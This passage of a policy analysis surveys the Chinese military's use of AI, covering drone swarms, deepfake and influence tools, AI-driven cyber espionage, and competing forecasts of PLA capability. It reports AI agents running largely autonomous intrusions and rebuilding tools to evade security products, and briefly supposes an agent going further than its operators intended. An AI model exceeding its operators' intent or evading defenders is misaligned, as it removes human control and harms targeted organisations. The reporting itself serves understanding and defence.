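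Undersea vehicles need more autonomy, but mainly for navigation. An operator cannot steer a submerged vehicle by radio from a distant base, so it must follow a stored route or find its own way. A vehicle that only lays mines or listens for submarines needs to do little more. The parade did not show whether either vehicle could select and attack a ship.

Large reconnaissance drones are closer to regular service. In December 2024 observers saw a WZ-9 operating intermittently from a base in the South China Sea, and the Department of War considered the type semi-operational. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, writes that the maker of the CH-7 and CH-9 would exhibit "full-scale operational units" of both. This phrase describes the aircraft's condition and does not establish that a PLA unit has received them.

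### The Pentagon's judgement of the AI features

In its December 2025 report, the Department of War found that the AI features advertised at the 2024 Zhuhai show were either "aspirational", such as future abilities for loyal wingmen and advanced swarm manoeuvres, or "modest", performing narrow tasks. More generally, China had advertised unmanned systems that used AI for navigation and coordination, but most still needed people to program fixed targets, pilot them remotely or provide extensive inputs.

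This is the most direct official assessment of the question, and it deserves some extra weight because the Pentagon has little reason to play down Chinese capabilities. But the report covers 2024 and early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December.

The newer evidence shows more progress in aircraft than in autonomy. The FH-97A now flies, and state television has shown Atlas. At the 2026 air show, Chinese state media said two new attack drones, the CS-200 and CS-500, could operate in autonomous swarms. AsiaOne's *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026) reports that some systems at the show were still prototypes and that others would need close integration with sensors and command networks. This evidence does not overturn the Pentagon's judgement, but it cannot confirm that the judgement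 still holds, because displays reveal little about software.

### Whether the PLA is learning the wrong lesson from Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have relied on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which operators fly through an onboard camera and expect to lose, and have rarely used swarms. The Institute for the Study of War argues that the PLA is drawing the wrong lesson because it had already invested in swarms and large, sophisticated drones before the 2022 invasion. PLA writers tend to treat the cheap drones as a temporary stage. *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine* (Bloj, 2026) also reports that the PLA regards the war as a "transitional phase" before the large-scale use of AI and swarms.

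One of the institute's examples is a *PLA Daily* commentary on Rubikon, Russia's specialized drone organization. The commentary praised Rubikon's results and its links between front-line units and developers, but left out its use of cheap drones. Another article said unmanned warfare does not necessarily cost less, and cited American drones worth millions of dollars. Chinese technical journals have proposed complex machines for landing operations, including an amphibious drone for fighting in cities. The institute also argues that Xi's purges make it risky for officers to depart from established policy.

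The institute draws on selected publications, purchases and exercises, and does not claim to have reviewed everything the PLA has written. It accepts that the PLA is also experimenting with cheap drones, and that the Chinese approach may prove better. It cites the J-6 conversions as a sign of the PLA's interest in AI-enabled swarms, but this example counts against its argument, because an obsolete fighter on a one-way flight is an expendable weapon, and automatic flight control does not make a group of them a swarm.

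Most FPV drones could not cross the Taiwan Strait, so the PLA needs larger aircraft, or ships and aircraft that can carry small drones within range. According to China Brief's *Autonomous Battlefield*, the PLA has relied heavily on drones in simulated landings, with precision airdrops to support the invading troops. Cheap FPV drones would matter much more once invading troops were fighting on land.

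Evidence from after June weakens the institute's argument somewhat. The state aircraft maker AVIC said it planned to use car-manufacturing methods to build the CS-200 and CS-500 drones, on production lines meant to make 10,000 a year and at most 100,000. Both resemble the Iranian Shahed, which Russia uses against Ukraine, and the CS-200 can carry 50 kilograms. *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026) describes two more low-cost drones for mass production. However, these are makers' plans, and the PLA has not announced an order for such numbers.

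The institute lists what would show a real shift in the PLA itself: purchases on the scale seen in Ukraine, many more FPV drones in exercises, large-scale operator training, and FPV companies inside regular combat brigades. The use of fibre-optic drones in exercises is a small step in that direction.

Lee and Bondar examined more than 90 Chinese sources and found that Chinese experts document new tactics from Ukraine within four months, but the PLA needs at least a year to adopt them. It can sometimes respond sooner. Four and a half months after Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers at their bases, the PLA practised defending against a similar infiltration, but an exercise is much easier to arrange than new units or equipment. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's effort the most systematic of any outside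 power, while also noting the limits of learning from a war that China is not fighting.

### Whether China leads the United States in swarms

One PLA-affiliated patent application on swarming dates from 2009, and those who believe China is ahead can cite it as evidence of an early start. But a patent application describes an idea and may never lead to a working system. In 2021 the PLA itself named swarms as an area in which it could aim to overtake the United States, while conceding that American drone technology was better overall.

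Public demonstrations do not settle how autonomous drone swarms are. In October 2016 US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and in 2017 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation flew 119. The difference in size is little evidence of which swarm coordinated better or would have survived jamming.

American warnings about Chinese swarms often concern weaknesses in American defences. In a report cited by Asia Times, the Center for a New American Security argues that Chinese swarms could overwhelm US forces that lack enough counter-drone weapons. US troops have already fired missiles worth millions of dollars at drones costing tens of thousands. This is a serious weakness, but a large number of preprogrammed drones could exploit it too, so the warning is not evidence that China has better swarm software.

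To compare both countries' swarms fairly, testers would jam each swarm's operator link and satellite navigation, remove a third of its drones in flight, and move its targets after launch. They would then count the tasks each swarm completed, the targets it misidentified and the operators it needed. Neither military is likely to publish such results, but outsiders could still learn something from repeated exercises under jamming, purchases after a trial, and the creation of regular swarm units.

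China has a stronger claim to lead in manufacturing. FPRI considers it far ahead of the rest of the world in battery production, and its factories could probably replace lost drones quickly in a long war. But outsiders can learn little from production capacity about how well the drones would work together after losing contact with their operators.

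## Cyber operations and influence campaigns

The PLA prepares to attack what an opponent's leaders, soldiers and voters believe, as well as the opponent's equipment. Its theorists treat those beliefs as a separate field of battle, the "cognitive domain". According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA uses the term to cover the emotions, perceptions, values and reasoning that shape people's decisions.

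The PLA used to divide war into land, sea and air, and added space and cyber in the 1990s. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), it now sees war as having physical, information and cognitive domains. Sinking a supply ship is an attack in the physical domain, corrupting the database that tracks its cargo is one in the information domain, and convincing a garrison that no more ships will come is one in the cognitive domain. "Cognitive domain operations" have been the PLA's main concept for influencing people online since the late 2010s. According to FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), PLA theorists present them as an extension of the older "Three Warfares" (psychological, public opinion and legal warfare).

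Such operations begin in peacetime because beliefs take time to change, and because China would not have to invade if Taiwan had already given up. During the PLA's exercises around the island in May and October 2024, accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens exaggerated the PLA's strength and claimed that the United States and Japan were unwilling to help. The Pentagon attributes this campaign to China, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. China has also tried intimidation, publishing the names and identity numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers whom it accused of spreading separatist propaganda.

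### What PLA units have asked for

PLA researchers have complained that they lack staff who know foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing material. Generative AI could fill that gap, and several requests for proposals call for such tools.

The most detailed one is for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and store them in a searchable "fake sample library". An operator could look up a person or an action, put a face from the library onto someone in a video, or generate a new scene with a voice track. Finding good source material is much of the work of making a forgery, so a unit with such a library could respond to events much faster.

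Other RFPs were for tools to choose an audience and plan a campaign:

- A system built on a language model would gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse the people whom the PLA wants to influence.
- A simulator would test social engineering, which means manipulating people into revealing secrets or weakening their own security.
- A third platform would map online communities and social ties, then show how a message spreads through them and how opinion shifts.

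Like the PLA's war games, the simulator and the platform would be only as good as their designers' assumptions, in this case about how people react to a rumour.

The PLA also wants protection from forgeries. One RFP called for four deepfake detection models and three sets of test data, presumably because one model may detect a forgery that another misses.

Some of the equipment is meant for use inside China. One RFP called for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another required such systems to work alongside translating loudspeakers, public-announcement drones and vehicle-mounted speakers. The purpose of other tools is less clear. Software that measures how a population reacts to an event could support a campaign abroad or help officials manage opinion at home.

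### Who runs the known campaigns

Several Chinese organizations run or support covert operations online, and reports about "Chinese disinformation" often merge them.

| Organization | What the public evidence links it to | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| PLA | RFPs for deepfake, profiling and simulation tools | Strong for the requests; use in a campaign not shown |
| Police | Spamouflage and "cyber special operations" | Fairly strong, from several independent sources |
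| Intelligence services | Phishing aimed at Taiwan's chip industry | Inferred from the choice of targets |
| Private contractors | AI tools for influence campaigns | Strong for development, weaker for use |

Spamouflage is a long-running network of fake accounts that praises Beijing and attacks its critics. In August 2023 Meta attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The best evidence of how the police work comes from status reports that one user asked ChatGPT to edit. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links this user to Chinese law enforcement and some of the activity to Spamouflage. The reports described more than 100 tactics and 300 operators in one province, who had experimented with locally installed models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

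In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but one company's refusal can't stop an operator who has other models to use. Two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. In another report, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments. Officials have little reason to invent such a poor result, so this figure is more believable than the user's claims of success.

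OpenAI has disclosed many other Chinese cases without naming an agency. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that four of ten operations the company disrupted in three months of 2025 probably came from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and criticized new data centres. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) described their effect as "basically nothing". OpenAI depends on data centres and benefits if their opponents look like foreign agents, so its account of this case warrants caution.

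### Taiwan's 2026 elections

The campaign before Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026 reached far more people. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that posts from 100 accounts drew more than 25 million views. The figure comes from Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, which found that the accounts mostly criticized the ruling Democratic Progressive Party.

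These accounts waited longer than Spamouflage's before turning to politics. Doublethink Lab and Vanderbilt University found fake personas that first posted about food, animals and celebrities, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. Some spent months attracting followers on Instagram with provocative AI-generated images, then began posting political messages on Threads as the vote approached. Others combined AI images with text written by human operators and were active during office hours.

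The researchers had started looking because a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was developing AI tools for disinformation. An earlier Vanderbilt study found that GoLaxy was exploring messages tailored to people with particular views. The researchers found no evidence in the 2026 campaign of such tailoring, which is the most feared use of AI in propaganda.

Taiwanese officials separately reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta and counted 2,150 AI videos, according to The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026). The accounts attacked the party that leads Taiwan's government, but the academic findings are consistent with the officials' claims. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) provides some direct evidence of AI use in content aimed at Taiwan. It describes a post on a Chinese content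 farm that still contained part of its prompt, an instruction to rewrite an article in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the editing history.

### Whether the campaigns change opinions

Twenty-five million views is slightly more than one for each person in Taiwan, but many views will have come from the same heavy users, and some from other fake accounts. View counts also do not measure whether readers believed the posts. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the posts.

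An account's existing audience seems to affect a post's reach more than who or what wrote the text. In a Russian case, OpenAI found that one prompt had produced seven tweets, and traced six of them to different accounts. The most successful came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and got over 150,000 views, while the least successful came from an account with 827 followers and got 57. AI therefore helps a campaign most if it helps build a following, which was the aim of the Taiwan personas.

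Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, none of them Chinese, and finds that most of their content drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest reach came through state broadcasters that already had an audience. Anthropic often catches operations during preparation, so failures probably make up a larger share of its sample than of all influence operations.

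A campaign may also work without changing anyone's mind. Researchers at Clemson University followed invented Russian stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that the aim was to change what people talk about. Chew (2026) reports in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that experts in Taiwan worry more about trust in democracy than about votes. In October a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people who supported a rival's candidate online were paid propagandists. Once voters know that fake accounts are common, anyone can dismiss real opponents as fake.

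View counts are a poor measure of how well police campaigns against dissidents work. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that counting likes and retweets misses how these campaigns combine online abuse with offline coercion. A fake obituary and threats to a family may silence one person even if nobody else sees them. The ChatGPT user claimed that some targets had stopped posting, although several of the named accounts were still active in November 2025.

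### How AI has helped Chinese hackers

Chinese operators first used language models mainly as assistants. A model can help with reconnaissance by summarizing public information about an organization before an attack. It can help trick an employee into giving up a password by writing a believable message in a language the attacker speaks badly. It can also fix commands and short programs that don't work.

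OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts that used ChatGPT for such messages and programs and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI said the activity had "hallmarks" of work for Chinese intelligence, which is a weaker claim than attributing it to a particular service. The users also asked how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek.

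By 2026 AI models were carrying out much of the work in cyber operations themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous espionage campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company now finds that criminals, activists and other governments' spies have adopted the same method. People still choose the targets and review what the models steal.

In one of the new cases, Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, targeted about fifty organizations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group's AI agents searched for previously unknown flaws in security products and found more than a dozen possible ones in network equipment in one month. Thirteen other agents collected public material, including pages from US military websites.

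Anthropic calls this espionage and says the collection matched state priorities, but it names no agency. The operators took over from the software only when attacking victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence unit. They may have been contractors, aspiring contractors or students with several motives. Anthropic also warns that skill is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an attack, since AI lets small groups do what once required a state.

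The PLA's cyber RFPs are mostly about protecting and monitoring networks. Units wanted software to find hidden entry points, lure intruders into decoy systems and suggest responses based on an intruder's past behaviour. One RFP, for testing encryption, apparently refers to a cipher that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as current ones. Many of these RFPs do not mention AI, so they are weaker evidence of military AI than the deepfake requests.

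### What the stronger models change

The attacks in Anthropic's report relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software, but they required less time and labor than before. Some breaches took two or three hours, and single operators handled dozens of victims at once. A Russian-linked group had agents rebuild its tools whenever security products recognized them, so defenders gained less time from each detection.

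None of these intrusions involved Anthropic's strongest models, so attackers can probably do more now than these cases show. Bans by American companies would not stop the PLA from using AI in cyber operations, because it can run capable open-weight models such as Zhipu's on its own servers.

Defenders can use the same models, and they have an advantage because they can examine their own source code and fix a flaw before anyone else finds it. But a fix protects only the machines that receive it. A cloud company can update its servers within hours, while a navy may have to wait until a ship returns to port. For the next few years, stronger models will probably help attackers most against old or rarely updated systems, which many armed forces, including the PLA, still have.

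### Forgeries and intrusions in a crisis

Hackers need access to a network whether they plan to spy on it or sabotage it. Suppose US technicians find Chinese software in the system that schedules tanker aircraft in the Pacific. In peacetime, they would probably treat it as espionage. During a blockade of Taiwan, they might conclude that China was about to ground the tankers and attack. The concern is realistic because American officials already believe that the Chinese hackers behind one campaign, Volt Typhoon, entered US infrastructure so that they could disrupt it. The situation would be even more dangerous if the network also carried nuclear orders.

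AI adds to this danger by letting attackers enter many networks at once, which looks more like preparation for war than a single intrusion does. An AI agent may also go further than its operators intended, and the other side would see only the agent's actions, not the operators' intent.

A forgery can cause a similar mistake. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, after a website invented an Israeli nuclear threat. That forgery was plain text, and a convincing video of an American admiral announcing strikes on Chinese ports would be harder to dismiss, especially if PLA software that monitors the news counted hundreds of copies as separate reports. Leaders who expect deepfakes may also make the opposite error and ignore a genuine offer to pull back.

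Such mistakes are more likely because many Chinese organizations are involved. The Pentagon expects China to use information operations during a blockade, so American analysts might take a fake surrender speech by Taiwan's president as a sign that a blockade was starting. But the police or a contractor could have made it without telling the PLA. The police user's reports describe operators who posed as US immigration officials and forged papers from a US county court, so some Chinese officials are evidently willing to impersonate American authorities.

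Leaders could use the telephone, or the planned US-China channel for AI incidents, to check a suspicious video or explain an intrusion. That would work only if Chinese officials answered quickly and knew what their own police and contractors were doing.

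## How capable the PLA is likely to become: the competing assessments

Analysts draw three conclusions from much the same evidence about the PLA's AI. Some think China is catching up with the United States and may overtake it. Others expect weak organization and a lack of combat experience to limit how much the PLA benefits from whatever technology it acquires. A more cautious group thinks outsiders cannot predict the result from open sources. Analysts disagree partly because they conflate how good the PLA's technology is with how well its troops would use it in a war.

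### The case that China is closing the gap

After reading thousands of purchase requests, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul concluded in *China's AI Arsenal* that the PLA "is delivering". They expect the PLA to keep the gap with the American military narrow because it runs many cheap experiments and learns even from the ones that fail. They think US forces still have more computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but their main worry is that Washington will be slow to put its own AI into service.

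A few people have gone further, including a former Pentagon software chief who said in 2021 that the United States had already lost the AI fight to China, according to a Financial Times story cited in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024). That claim now looks wrong, because five years later the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, and no public evidence shows that the PLA uses AI better than US forces do.

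The official American view is in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which the director of national intelligence presented to the Senate in March. It calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option* reports that the assessment also says China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Both statements concern AI as a whole, including companies and research, so they are weak evidence of what PLA units can do. The assessment also deals mainly with the following year, so it is a poor guide to 2035.

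The intelligence agencies were less alarmed about Taiwan than some American commanders. The Washington Times reports that the agencies judged Beijing to have no present plan to invade the island in 2027, whereas the commanders had warned that the PLA has orders to be ready by that year. Both can be right, because Beijing can order the PLA to be ready by 2027 without planning to attack then.

### The case that "peace disease" will blunt the technology

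The fullest sceptical study is *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a November report from the Washington research institute CSIS. The title is a Chinese expression for the harm a long peace does to an army. According to Chan's *China’s army infiltrated by ‘peace disease’ after years without a war*, a 2018 editorial in the PLA's newspaper said peace disease had reached every corner of the force. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and did not do well.

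Jones and colleagues interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere, many of whom had dealt directly with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. The researchers combined these accounts with documents and found likely weaknesses in six areas: command, operations far from China, undersea warfare, cooperation between the services, corruption and "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and attacking a target that wasn't planned in advance, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter.

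Dynamic targeting matters most for AI because the PLA wants AI largely to find and follow moving targets. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) cites interviews suggesting that China's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. If so, AI had not solved the problem by late 2026. But the weakness also explains why the PLA is buying so much targeting software, and it may shrink as more units receive that software.

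These interviews are valuable because they don't depend on Chinese texts. A Japanese pilot who has met Chinese fighters many times can tell whether their crews fly predictably or seem to wait for instructions. But the pilot can't see the software in a Chinese command post, and in peacetime Chinese crews may hide what they can do. Most interviewees are anonymous, and they come largely from countries that see China as a rival. Jones and colleagues also deliberately looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies focused too much on strengths. They accept that China has improved in almost every area and that the US military would also have serious trouble in such a war.

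RAND researcher Heath (2025) argues in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power and is not preparing for war. Eli Tirk disputes this in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*. He points out that the People's Armed Police, a separate force under the Central Military Commission, now handles unrest at home, which leaves the PLA free to train for war. Tirk is more convincing about the PLA's purpose, but the PLA could still fight badly, and it remains under political controls that might slow it down.

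The PLA can also work around its shortcomings. Sceptics often say that China has too few landing ships to invade Taiwan. Shugart (2026) replies in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* that the PLA has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles and built special bridges to unload ships without a port. Shugart does not discuss AI, but an assessment of the PLA's weaknesses in AI would likewise be incomplete if it left out what the PLA is doing about them.

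### Three experts, two kinds of comparison

In *Who holds the advantage?*, a July 2026 Brookings exchange, John Culver, Bruce Jones and Michael O'Hanlon compared the Chinese and American militaries as a whole. (Bruce Jones is not the Jones who led the CSIS study.) O'Hanlon wrote that China is "not even close to parity" and listed American leads in special operations, carrier operations and long-range logistics, among other fields. Jones gave China the upper hand in surface naval warfare and air defence inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

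Culver's answer explains much of the difference. He sees large American advantages worldwide, but in a war over Taiwan, China's missiles can reach every US base from Okinawa to beyond Guam, and few of those bases have hardened shelters. If the war depended on which side ran out of key munitions first, he thinks China would almost certainly have the advantage. Carrier experience, which counts for a lot in O'Hanlon's comparison, matters much less in a war fought 150 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

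AI hardly features in the exchange. O'Hanlon rates China equal or nearly equal in "most types of digital capability", and Jones expects China to use AI-enabled cyber tools against American satellites. If submarines, munitions and access to Japanese bases decide the war, matching American AI would be neither necessary nor sufficient for China to win.

All three agree that the United States has a strong lead under water, so AI would matter a great deal if it helped China find submarines. Culver warns that this lead could shrink even without AI. Los Angeles-class boats make up almost half of the roughly 50 American attack submarines, and the navy will soon retire them while building replacements slowly. Jones adds that China already outperforms the United States in large multipurpose undersea drones.

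### Why some analysts decline to predict

Researchers are losing the sources that would settle the argument. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) describes February 2025 rules from China's internet regulator that forbid people to share undisclosed information about weapons tests, drills, deployments and unit organization. Morris writes that it is "largely unknown" how AI and autonomous systems fit into Chinese strategy and campaign planning. He mostly blames the PLA, but he also wants Washington to restore public access to its translation service for foreign military texts, which could fill some of the gaps.

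In PLA-linked articles from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found reports of AI in logistics and training, but only concepts for using it to speed up decisions or coordinate groups of machines. This is weak evidence that no such applications exist, because the PLA has good reason to keep successful ones secret.

The cautious analysts are right that outsiders cannot measure the PLA's overall skill with AI, but outsiders can still draw some conclusions. For example, PLA authors have complained for years about a shortage of combat data, as one would expect in an army that last fought a major war in 1979.

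### What Chinese experts doubted, and what has changed

The most detailed account of the obstacles comes from Chinese authors. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, and 59 of them discussed barriers to it. PLA authors wrote 20 of those 59, and defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16. Most of these writers thought the United States was ahead, while many Americans feared that China was. One group at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

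Some of their doubts are now out of date. They described AI as "weak", meaning it could handle only narrow tasks with clear boundaries and could not reason beyond calculation. The best models no longer fit that description, and PLA units can now download capable Chinese ones.

The PLA has also changed its training. In June 2025 it created a university for the Information Support Force, which runs its networks, with ten majors that include big data and data links. The PLA has added training centres, as well as units that specialize in playing the enemy, according to T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army study.

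PLA authors were still complaining in 2024 and 2025 that real-world data was scarce and poorly integrated. They also doubted how well officers understood AI, a problem that better models may not solve.

### Data, testing and standards

Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the Chinese military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others said the PLA tracked its data poorly, so one service might not know that another had already recorded what it needed. Even a real battle would not fully make up for the PLA's lack of combat data, because people would have to label the recordings correctly, and in the confusion they might not know whether a radar echo came from a destroyer or a decoy.

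This weakness would probably appear in the first days of a war. Armed forces reserve some radar settings for wartime so that an enemy cannot record them beforehand. Software trained on an American destroyer's peacetime signals might therefore label the ship "unknown". The PLA could recover if it collected new signals, labelled them and sent updated software to its units within days. PLA researchers are also working on artificial data and on methods that need fewer examples, but artificial data cannot include a signal that nobody in China has detected.

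Testing AI is hard for every military. Suppose a drone is required to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones less than 1 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that it meets this requirement, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The result holds only for the conditions they tested, so rain, smoke or a new type of vehicle would require more trials. Many of the PLA's AI projects have small budgets and last only a few months, which leaves little time or money for live tests on this scale.

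Chinese authors also point out that a drone can pass tests on its own and still fail in a swarm. Poor testing would be especially dangerous in war because every unit running the same software would share its faults. If the software caused a few attacks on their own side, commanders might switch it off, and the PLA would lose the speed that the software was meant to provide.

Weak standards would make it harder for systems to share data. One article described development as taking place in "scattered and chaotic conditions". If two companies use different data formats, a drone from one may not be able to send a target's position to a missile unit using the other's software. Staff officers would then have to retype the coordinates under severe time pressure. The United States has the same problem, which some Chinese authors believe delayed larger American purchases of unmanned systems.

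### Sensors and data links

In Bresnick's sample, the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China made many kinds of sensors, but that their quality was well below the best foreign ones. Other authors said it was hard to tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters, and that drones often could not send their data to a processing centre in real time.

In a war, China might collect plenty of images that arrive too late to be useful. It could strike runways and fuel tanks effectively in the first hours, but it would do worse against ships and mobile launchers once they had scattered and jamming had slowed its data links.

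Some Chinese authors propose making up for poor quality with large numbers of sensors in the air, at sea and in space. The rapid growth of China's surveillance fleet to more than 500 satellites fits this idea. More satellites shorten the time between images of the same ship, even if each image is mediocre, but they also add to the data that the links must carry.

### Command, corruption and inexperience

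In PLA units, a military commander and a political commissar share authority. Party leaders consider this a strength because it protects party control. Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement and delay in combat. AI would not remove such a delay. If analysing a ship's position took 20 minutes and approving an attack took 30, software that cut the analysis to 2 minutes would reduce the total only from 50 minutes to 32. In that time, a carrier travelling at 30 knots would move about 30 kilometres.

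The arrangement might work better than this in practice, since commissars could defer to commanders in a war. The purges are a further strain. According to Culver, Xi has dismissed at least 53 per cent of the PLA's three- and four-star officers since 2024. Tirk expects the dismissals to hurt planning for large joint operations but to have little effect on front-line units' fighting ability.

Corruption is harder to allow for because nobody knows where it is. Jones and colleagues mention defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records. In a war, missiles might fail to launch, or repair-scheduling software might skip an engine whose records show an overhaul that never happened. Corruption affects research too. In November 2025 the PLA barred four leading universities from procurement in one of its five regional commands for coordinating their bids on two research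 projects, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025). Rigged bidding may keep the best design from winning, although this case also shows that the PLA catches some offenders. Culver adds that corruption could make Chinese leaders doubt their own weapons, which might make them less willing to start a war.

Inexperience affects how people react when the technology goes wrong. The Chinese air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967. Its exercises are often scripted, and Chinese studies have called some pilot training "nanny-style". One mistake can end a career. Pilots in such a system have little reason to practise responding to a false target on their screens, yet in combat they would have to notice the error and decide quickly whether to trust their own eyes.

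American forces have much more combat experience, including with AI in the 2026 war against Iran. But they have not recently fought a major power, as O'Hanlon and the CSIS researchers acknowledge. Nobody knows how much of this advantage would last through the first week of a war in which both sides could jam, deceive and destroy each other's networks.

### Why the forecasts differ

Some forecasts treat systems that the PLA is still developing or requesting as capabilities it already has. *China's AI Arsenal* describes the PLA as "delivering", but its examples are swarms that the PLA "is developing" and robots that it "is also asking" manufacturers to build. These examples show effort and speed, but they don't show that the PLA has working products. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat an old complaint in a Chinese journal as proof of a current weakness.

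Because the PLA is secretive, analysts on both sides can fill gaps in the evidence with their own assumptions. They will assume that the PLA has hidden its best systems if they expect it to be competent, or its accidents if they expect it to fail.

Institutions and individual authors also have reasons to overstate or understate China's capabilities. A defence ministry that wants money has an interest in portraying its enemy as strong, and O'Hanlon warns that America should not "talk itself down too much" while rallying a response to China. Governments that want to deter Beijing or reassure their allies have an interest in portraying China as weak. Chinese authors risk their careers if they criticize the PLA too openly, but some benefit from reporting problems. The sensor executive who found Chinese products inferior, for example, went on to call for state funding for the industry.

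The PLA's official self-criticism is ambiguous for a similar reason. Blasko (2019), a retired US Army officer, told a congressional commission that the PLA's growing public criticism of its own commanders cast doubt on its leaders' confidence. That is a fair inference, but the criticism may also mean that the PLA is trying to fix these problems.

The most important difference is between inventing a technology and adopting it. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and some were better armoured. But many French tanks had no radio, and French commanders spread a large share of their tanks among the infantry. German divisions trained to move and fight as a group. AI could follow the same pattern. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul note that in Ukraine, training operators and keeping drones from destroying friendly ones mattered as much as the drones themselves.

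The United States has better models but buys weapons slowly, and in early 2026 it barred one of its own leading AI companies from government work. China could gain an advantage with inferior technology if the PLA put last year's model into every brigade while the Pentagon was still negotiating over a newer one.

### What each position expects for 2027 and 2035

The PLA's official deadlines include 2027 and 2035, and its leaders want AI to be central to how it fights by 2035. None of these analysts gives dated forecasts for military AI alone, so the table extends their arguments to those years.

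| Position | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| China is closing the gap | Many units use AI for narrow tasks; the United States still leads overall | Rough parity, with a Chinese lead where mass production matters, as in drones |
| Organization and inexperience will blunt the technology | Good equipment, but slow and unreliable results against moving targets | Much better equipment; similar problems unless command and training change |
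| Open sources cannot settle it | No confident forecast | Anything from showpieces to a force that equals or surpasses the American one |

The sceptics have the stronger case about 2027, because the year is almost here and an army cannot replace its habits of command in twelve months. Tirk, who takes the PLA's ambitions seriously, wrote in April that it had not yet reached its 2027 benchmark. However, according to Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, the Pentagon sees continued progress towards that goal despite the purges. The Pentagon also thinks the purges may eventually produce a more capable force, though Jones and colleagues see a risk that Xi is choosing replacements for loyalty rather than skill.

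The sceptical case is much weaker for 2035. ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, and nine more years of progress could shrink several of the obstacles. Better models may learn from less data, find errors in maintenance records and translate between incompatible formats. They would help less with a commissar who delays an attack or a pilot who is afraid to report a mistake, so doubts about the PLA's organization will probably outlast doubts about its software.

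### Signs to watch

Five kinds of evidence would help to show which forecast is right.

| Sign | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A unit buys the same system again, in larger numbers | The prototype worked well enough to keep | The PLA does not publish all follow-up orders |
| Ordinary brigades in several regions use it routinely | Adoption has spread beyond test units | State media choose which brigades to film |
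| Exercises have jamming, moving targets and an opponent free to win | The PLA is finding faults before a war does | An organizer can script a defeat too |
| Officer schools examine students on when to reject AI advice | Training is catching up with the software | A course title reveals little about the teaching |
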